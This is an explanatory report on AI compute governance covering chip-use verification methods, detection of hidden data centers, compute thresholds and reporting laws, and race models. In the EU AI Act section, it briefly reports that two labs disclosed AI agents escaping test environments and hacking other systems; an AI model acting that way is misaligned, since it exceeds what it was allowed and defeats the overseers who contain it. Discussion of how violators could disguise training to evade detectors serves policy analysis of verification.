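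Concentrating chips does little to make these features more secure, because a chip has the same design flaws wherever it is, but it does make inspecting samples of chips for tampering easier. The features would be most valuable if chips stayed scattered. Scher and colleagues think that gathering chips in monitored sites is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying them. They expect that another two to five years of development would be needed before overseers could rely on the chips' own features instead.

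### Network taps

Network taps are separate devices that would record samples of the data passing between servers or chips. If the traffic did not fit the declared work, the overseer would investigate. Engineers could add taps to existing data centers and keep the design simple enough for both sides to inspect. But the taps would need the keys to any encrypted traffic, and capturing all traffic between chips would require new networking hardware. Researchers also have no reliable way to tell from the traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared work.

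*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between a data center and the outside world. The monitoring device, which has been designed but not built, would compute hashes of all the data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered. The overseer would receive only the hashes and would later choose some at random. The company would then have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the work the company declared. Optical splitters would show the company exactly what the overseer receives, so the two sides would not need a processor that both trust.

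If a company misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. The device is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it would not stop the work itself. It depends on physical monitoring of the site to rule out other connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They give no cost for equipping real data centers.

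Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data traffic between groups of chips instead of interpreting it. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry enough data to answer users' requests in text but not enough for the group to take part in a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see the company's code.

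Concentration would directly help verification that uses taps at the edge of a data center, because the number of connections to guard depends mostly on the number of sites. It would help less with taps between chips, because a site with more chips needs more taps.

### Sensors

Baker and colleagues propose using sensors that measure physical effects of computing, such as electric current and heat, together with a separate group of chips that both sides can guard. The overseer would use those chips to repeat random parts of the declared training and check that the results matched. It would also compare the data center's power use with the power that the declared work should have needed. A large excess would suggest undeclared work.

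The smallest margin of error might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Estimating the amount of computing done is still hard, and Kimpson and colleagues say it is unclear how tightly sensor readings can bound the amount of hidden computing.

It has proved easier to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The software caught only 48 to 88 percent of one kind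 of disguised training, but a second check raised this to at least 98 percent.

Those last figures come from a summary in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which also describes a similar test by Rahman and Tajdari. Their test used readings that chips report about themselves and reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but it detected only 43 percent of one kind of disguised training.

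Kimpson tried the opposite approach, also on a single H200, using software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

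This is the best result so far, but the conditions were easy. The model had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody adjusted the disguises to fool this detector. The method also needs complete and unfalsified recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are faulty, it can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An overseer could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips triggered them at the same time, as they probably would during a large run. Having many chips in one place would make it easier to compare their alarms.

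A single meter where power enters a building or rack would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether such a meter could detect training, using a mathematical model of a data center. Training repeats the same steps many times, so its power use rises and falls regularly. A meter taking about ten readings a second can detect this pattern, though it is harder to detect at the building or rack than at the chip. This method benefits more from large sites than any other sensor method, since one meter could cover thousands of chips.

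### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The other three layers rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. The papers on OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

Under a whistleblower program, overseers would meet employees regularly and in private. Employees could see some of what their employer had declared and report anything false, perhaps anonymously or for a reward. In interviews, overseers would ask staff a narrow set of agreed questions and look for inconsistent answers. Intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted communications and hacking without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

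All three layers have long precedents and need no new technology. How well they would work is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues expect these layers to weaken if AI systems take over more of the work and projects need fewer people.

Concentrating AI chips in a few labs would help interviewers by giving them fewer employers to visit. It would help whistleblower programs less, because a program at the five largest labs would not reach the staff of a secret project elsewhere. Intelligence agencies probably know the largest sites already, so they would spend most of their effort looking for smaller ones.

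### What overseers could use now

Baker and colleagues conclude that violators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on several open problems. These include checking that a finished chip matches its design, estimating how much power a given computing task should need, and building clusters that rival governments can both trust. They recommend starting with pilot programs, then having expert teams attack the systems to expose weaknesses, and only then moving to mass production. The layers based on people could start with relatively little preparation.

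Scher and Thiergart also think that the vast majority of methods need years of research, but they argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could enter data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Meanwhile, engineers could develop a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to add to existing chips in less than two years.

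Concentration helps inspection more than other methods of verification, because the work grows with the number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so inspecting a few hundred AI sites would have a precedent in scale. Scher and Thiergart add that when chips are in few countries, fewer governments have to take part. But inspectors would work close to some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that badly designed verification could leak those secrets and concentrate information and power in the overseer.

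### Finding data centers from outside

Epoch AI tracks large data centers using satellite images, building permits and information about their power supply. The method requires no access to the sites, but it has located only a small part of the world's chips. Intelligence agencies should be able to find more.

A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 145 megawatts of power. Satellites can see the substations and transmission lines needed to supply it, and the waste heat shows up in infrared images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

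Parshall estimates that satellites can easily detect sites only above about 10 megawatts. Not counting cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to match the computing power of about 12,000 H100s. So as chips become more efficient, a site too small for satellites to detect easily can hold more computing power.

Electricity meters might reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. A cluster with its own meter would almost always stand out, because few businesses use so much power so steadily. In one sample of large buildings, only 0.8 percent had a comparably steady load. Parshall relied on existing data about meters and buildings and did not try to find real AI clusters.

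Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into local lines with the amounts on customers' meters and reduced cannabis growers' theft of electricity by more than 80 percent. Where meter data were inconclusive, inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that they would in many cases need about 30,000 inspections a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a secret network, roughly the number that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

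Baker and colleagues use satellite images and public information only to supplement their six layers of verification, because a determined government could evade both. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) describe how separate data centers can now train a model together, which weakens any detection method that looks for a single very large site. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers, since only a few companies make the chips.

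### Registering every cluster above 16 chips

The MIRI draft sets a far lower limit than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues consider. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days, every country would have to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s and place them in monitored facilities.

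The drafters chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The table gives the drafters' estimates for clusters of different sizes, using their target dates for finding the clusters. For the smallest clusters, those dates are later than the treaty's deadline.

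| Cluster size (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for finding them | Usefulness of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Limited |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

Except for the very largest clusters, each target date is about when a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run. The drafters consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. For the smaller clusters, they rely on sales records, mandatory reporting (which some governments already require of large developers), whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market. They think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

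The drafters assume, based on data from Pilz and colleagues, that a few very large clusters hold most of the world's AI chips. This concentration would help overseers at the start, because they could register most of the chips within days, although finding most of the clusters would take much longer.

With such a low limit, small clusters still matter. Suppose 99 percent of a world stock of 20 million H100e were in a few monitored sites. The other 1 percent, or 200,000 H100e, could form 12,500 clusters of 16. On the drafters' assumptions, it would be about 1,700 times the computing power needed to reach the draft's limit in 100 days. The drafters make the same point about old chips that nobody has located, saying that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their share of the total.

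The MIRI draft would therefore add to the existing concentration by moving small clusters into larger monitored data centers, where their owners could keep using them remotely. This would change where the chips are, but not who owns or uses them. Inspectors could monitor the chips of a thousand small companies in one building, even if none of those companies had a large lab share or owner share.

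A limit this low would also involve consumers' equipment. Baker and colleagues point out that 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so checking the use of tens of AI chips would mean checking that nobody had assembled the same computing power from gaming cards. Partly for this reason, they set their own limit in the thousands, and they suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be more practical.

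The MIRI limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, so the drafters want to ban research on better algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold a fixed limit indefinitely. Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, they see oversight of the most advanced systems mainly as a way to give governments time to prepare defenses.

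## Experience with compute thresholds and reporting laws

Governments have mostly asked AI companies to report their largest training runs or to publish plans for managing the risks. Most of these rules apply only above a compute threshold, the amount of training compute at which legal duties begin. Since 2023 the United States government has introduced and withdrawn two sets of rules, while the European Union and three American states have passed laws that still stand.

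The third column of the table gives the number of H100 chips that would cross each threshold in 100 days at 30 percent utilization.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | 39,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| The same order, biology models | 10^23 operations | 39 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | 10^26 operations | 39,000 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
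| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus a revenue test | 39,000 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

None of these rules makes a developer get permission before it trains a model, so they provide experience with monitoring but not with licensing.

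### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover training activities and plans, measures to protect the model's parameters from theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

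The order also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with fast connections, to report its location and total capacity. Unlike a threshold for training runs, this rule applied however the owner used the chips. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. The largest known site in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, so whether it had to be reported depended on which format the owner assumed.

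The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would report every quarter on any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, which is the kind of advance notice a licensing authority would need. They would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS.

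BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about two months of one person's time per company each year. BIS also noted that the threshold was higher than the compute of virtually all models then in use.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized its proposal. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later, so the main threshold never applied to a released model publicly known to exceed it. BIS kept companies' answers confidential, so the public cannot judge how complete they were.

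### Limits on where chips could go

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes it as controlling who could import advanced chips, how many they could buy, where they could install them and how they had to secure them. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the controls also covered the most advanced AI models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

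The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the main limits on chips. Buyers could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without a license. In most countries outside a group of close allies, buyers without special approval could together import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips. Companies with the highest level of approval could place no more than 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one of those countries.

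The 7 percent limit is the only rule discussed here that capped a share instead of a fixed amount. It applied to a share of one company's chips, not the world's, so it would not have reduced any company's share of the world's chips. If it had affected where companies put their chips, it would have kept more of them in the United States and allied countries, where American inspectors could most easily reach them.

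A country at the framework's limit of 50,000 chips could have trained a model above the framework's own threshold. At 30 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Those chips would be 0.25 percent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The limits never took effect. According to BIS, companies had 120 days after publication to comply, and up to a year for a few provisions. Shortly before the 120 days ended in May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the agency also promised a replacement.

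### The European threshold

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the level the American rules used. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the total includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular skills).

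By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models above this threshold, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had trained 23 of them. The rest came from companies such as Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Concentration helps an overseer here, since dealing with five companies would cover about 70 percent of the models.

Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a given model is above the threshold. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high precision. It inferred many of the others from the models' test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also lists 22 more models that may be above the threshold.

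Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An estimate based on test scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while one based on the size of the cluster and the length of the run is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 30 percent utilization. OpenAI could determine the actual figure from its records, and its cloud provider could do the same for the part of the run it hosted.

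The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

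Ord (2025) pointed out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market. A lab could therefore make its best model much more capable and use it internally without regulators or the public knowing.

### State laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have made it a new covered model. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, adopted in 2025, keeps the 10^26 threshold but also uses a company's revenue to decide which duties apply. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days.

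New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to The Paypers, a financial news site, they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has already opened registration. Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

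A revenue test applies to the company rather than the training run. Ord thinks the difficulty of seeing what happens inside labs may strengthen the case for this approach, which lawyers call entity-based regulation. It could cover all of a lab's work, including experiments and models it never releases. But a lab with ample funding from investors and few customers could train a very large model and stay below the revenue threshold.

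### How many models the thresholds will catch

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The table gives their median estimates, with the ranges that contain 90 percent of their simulations in brackets. The first two columns of figures count all models released by the end of the year. The last counts only models released that year whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which is one way to define a relative threshold.

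| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Near the largest run, that year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 14 (7 to 25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 15 (6 to 29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 16 (7 to 31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 15 (7 to 35) |

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. In its median forecast, developers release 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date would cover about 15 new models in each of those years.

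To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute and the 3.4-fold growth in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They also assumed that in 2025 and 2026, 40 percent of AI compute would go to training released models, and 30 percent after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of training compute.

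The 33 models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 are consistent with the forecast of 45 by the end of that year. The method's 90 percent ranges also contained all the actual counts of models released from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the forecast used data from the same years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers by a different method. It starts from spending on the largest cluster and projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario has 61 by 2030 and its aggressive one has 528. The central case assumes that a developer will have a $200 billion training cluster in 2030.

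Both forecasts probably miss some models because they rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many small ones. When Epoch AI made its forecast, at least 324 models had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were on the list. The omission matters less for models close to the largest. Neither forecast counts modified versions of existing models separately, although the law may apply to some of them. The EU law may not apply to some of the models Kumar and Manning count, for example because their developers release them only in China.

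### Thresholds and run share

As the world's computing capacity grows, a training run at a fixed threshold uses a smaller share of it. At a third of their peak speed, the AI chips operating in 2025 could perform about 10^29 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have used 0.01 percent of that, so the world had capacity for about 10,000 such runs. If capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the same run will use about 0.0006 percent of a year's output in 2028, and there will be capacity for about 175,000. Labs will use most of that capacity for other things, but many more developers will be able to afford a run above the threshold.

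A relative threshold set at one tenth of the largest run would stay at a fixed share of the world's computing as long as the largest run's share didn't change. For example, if the largest run kept using about half a percent of a year's output, the threshold would stay at 0.05 percent.

If the largest training run took a larger share of the available training compute, fewer developers would be near a relative threshold, and a regulator would have fewer companies to oversee. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run took half of all the compute that went into released models, at most two developers could train a model that large. If it took 5 percent, up to 20 could. They assume a value between the two.

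Kumar and Manning's percentages are shares of the compute that goes into released models, not of all AI compute. If the largest run takes half a percent of all AI compute, their range of 5 to 50 percent implies that all released models together take between 1 and 10 percent. That is much closer to the roughly 5 percent of its compute that OpenAI used for final runs than to the 40 percent that Kumar and Manning assume. Their forecast still gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had counted 24. The forecast count therefore seems about right, but later forecasts could be wrong if labs change how they divide their compute.

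Relative thresholds also have drawbacks. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends partly on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how falling costs give more people a reason to acquire an ability once a lab has demonstrated it. A threshold that rises with the largest run would stop covering models with that ability just as they became common.

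A regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning suggest measuring it at the start of each three-month period and applying the result to every model trained in that period. Today, a regulator could get that number only from developers' reports.

### Thresholds as a first filter

The best-known defense of thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), argues that regulators should use them as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Compute predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its abilities, which in turn predict its risk. Because each prediction is imprecise, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude measure of risk. They conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger light requirements such as notification and testing, and that test results should determine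 which safeguards a developer needs.

Compute is a worse measure of risk than some alternatives, but it has practical advantages as a filter. It is available before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, and cloud companies can check it. A developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold usually gets a weaker model. A threshold also exempts small developers, since in 2024 the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million to rent, and those for 10^25 about $7 million. Heim and Koessler compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess the risks they pose.

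Using compute only as an initial filter addresses the complaint that it is a poor measure of danger, because nobody has to rely on it for the final judgment. But the filter still has to catch the models that need scrutiny, and changes in how labs use compute have made that harder.

Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A compute threshold can still work as a filter, since most of a lab's experiments help it build models that will cross the threshold anyway. The small share matters more if the risk comes from something other than the released model, such as an unreleased system that helps with the lab's own research. The cluster rule in Biden's order would have given the government some information about computing outside final training runs, but the laws now in force have no equivalent.

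Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. This seemed reasonable in 2024 because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14 percent. But Ord reports that for Grok 4, xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as on pre-training, so counting only pre-training would have missed about half the total. The EU's broader definition works better in such cases, though it leaves companies to decide how much of the compute used to generate synthetic training data to attribute to each model.

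Ord's main argument is that more inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer requests, can make up for a smaller training run. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute gives about the same improvement as three to ten times as much pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under every general threshold, might therefore perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute on each task.

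This example is uncertain because the estimate covers a wide range. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases. If each were worth a threefold increase in pre-training compute, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. If each were worth a tenfold increase, it would match one trained with 10^28. The gains also tend to stop after a few tenfold increases, although labs keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model.

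Using so much compute on each task is expensive, so a developer could not easily offer it to millions of users. The loophole matters most for someone who needs very good answers to a few questions, such as how to make a biological weapon. Such an attacker could start from a published model and would not need a large share of the world's chips.

Ord does not think regulators should give up thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute, and those models also improve with more inference. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, though that would make the rules more complicated. They could also rely more on tests of what models can do with plenty of compute. The EU can already classify a model by its abilities, and the code of practice for its AI law tells developers to take inference into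 account. California would have to change its law.

### Cloud companies as reporting points

If developers' own reports are hard to check, the companies that rent them chips could provide a second source. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities, including their names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses. BIS proposed rules in January 2024, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes their fate as uncertain after the order was revoked.

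Until the department set its own criteria, a run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer could have met the first condition without the second. For example, 39,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but their combined peak speed is only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second in 16-bit format and 8 × 10^19 in 8-bit format. The cluster also had to be in a single data center, so a run split between two sites might not have counted. BIS removed the single-site condition when it proposed its rules for American developers in September 2024, though it also required faster connections between the machines.

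The rules would not have covered OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American companies. Extending the rules to domestic customers would be useful because these two labs rent nearly all their chips, but it would reveal less about the other leading labs. The five largest labs used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.9 million of these, and Meta rented about 90,000 more, so cloud companies' records could cover about half of the five labs' compute. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have to report most of the rest themselves.

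A lab may also rent from several cloud companies, each of which sees only part of the lab's compute use. Someone would have to combine their records to find the total and to notice a run spread across several providers. A regulator could do this fairly easily if a few companies supplied most of the chips, as they do now. Ord expects cloud reporting to become less effective if inference matters more, because smaller, more scattered data centers can do it. This weakness applies less to pre-training, which still benefits from tens of thousands of chips in one place.

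Cloud companies also have their own interests. Google has promised to cover some debts for data centers that serve Anthropic, so it would lose money if a regulator stopped the lab from using them. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google while its own lab competes with both. A cloud company with such interests may be reluctant to report a valuable customer, and a lab may be reluctant to let a rival collect detailed records about its work. Labs have less reason for concern if the cloud company only has to count their compute.

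### Large labs and their regulators

When AI chips are concentrated in a few labs, a regulator has fewer companies to deal with, but each is more powerful. A government that licensed only a handful of labs would depend on them for most of its information about advanced AI. It might also hesitate to refuse a license to a company whose models its own agencies and much of the economy use. No government has yet licensed training runs at this scale, so the evidence is indirect.

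In 2026, Anthropic allowed the evaluation group METR to use internal data to assess whether its AI R&D was accelerating. METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a risk report Anthropic had released in August understated the acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

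The redactions kept the evidence from the public but not from the evaluators. A regulator with legal powers could also receive it in confidence, as BIS planned to do with companies' reports. The understated risk report is more worrying for existing laws, because most of them rely on what companies publish about themselves. Anthropic had let outsiders examine its internal data, which few companies do, and its own account still differed from theirs.

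Fines may also matter little to companies this large. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation would equal about eight minutes of its revenue, and the EU's maximum, 3 percent of yearly revenue, would equal about 11 days. A rule that let a regulator stop a training run would put much more pressure on a lab than either fine.

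Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would let the government block risky training runs. The largest labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

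David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The term means that an industry shapes its regulation to serve its own interests, often by making it harder for new competitors to enter. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, perhaps because they shared the concern or because slower competition would benefit all of them. Chatbot subscribers sued the companies that month, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

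Some parts of the plan would burden the leading labs most. The waiting period would apply to whichever company had the strongest model and would give its rivals time to catch up. The power to block a run would also apply to Anthropic. Other parts would favor large companies. Outside testing and resident evaluators would cost a company of Anthropic's size relatively little but could be a serious burden for a new one.

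The number of new companies that would bear that burden depends largely on the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover 81 models by the end of 2028, probably including many from companies much smaller than Anthropic. A relative threshold or a revenue test like New York's would exempt most of those smaller companies. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a fixed threshold than against a rule that applies only to the largest companies.

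Under a narrower rule, the regulator would still depend on the companies it oversees for its information. Evaluators would need access that a lab could not withdraw and the freedom to report what they found. METR worked at Anthropic's invitation, but Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, will provide early evidence of whether outsiders learn more when the law requires a lab to let them in.

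## Models of racing when chips are limited

Labs would be less resistant to rules that slow them down if they had less reason to race. Economists and AI researchers use mathematical models to study why developers race and what would reduce the pressure to do so. Most of these models leave out chips or assume each lab has its own supply. When labs compete for a limited supply, their incentives also depend on what share of the world's chips they already hold.

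### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so a weak team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

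A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity and is 0 if teams do not care who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is ε/n, the added chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

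s = µ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with µ set to 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
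| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Risk rises with enmity (e) and usually with the number of teams. It falls as µ increases, because skimping on safety then helps a team less. More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

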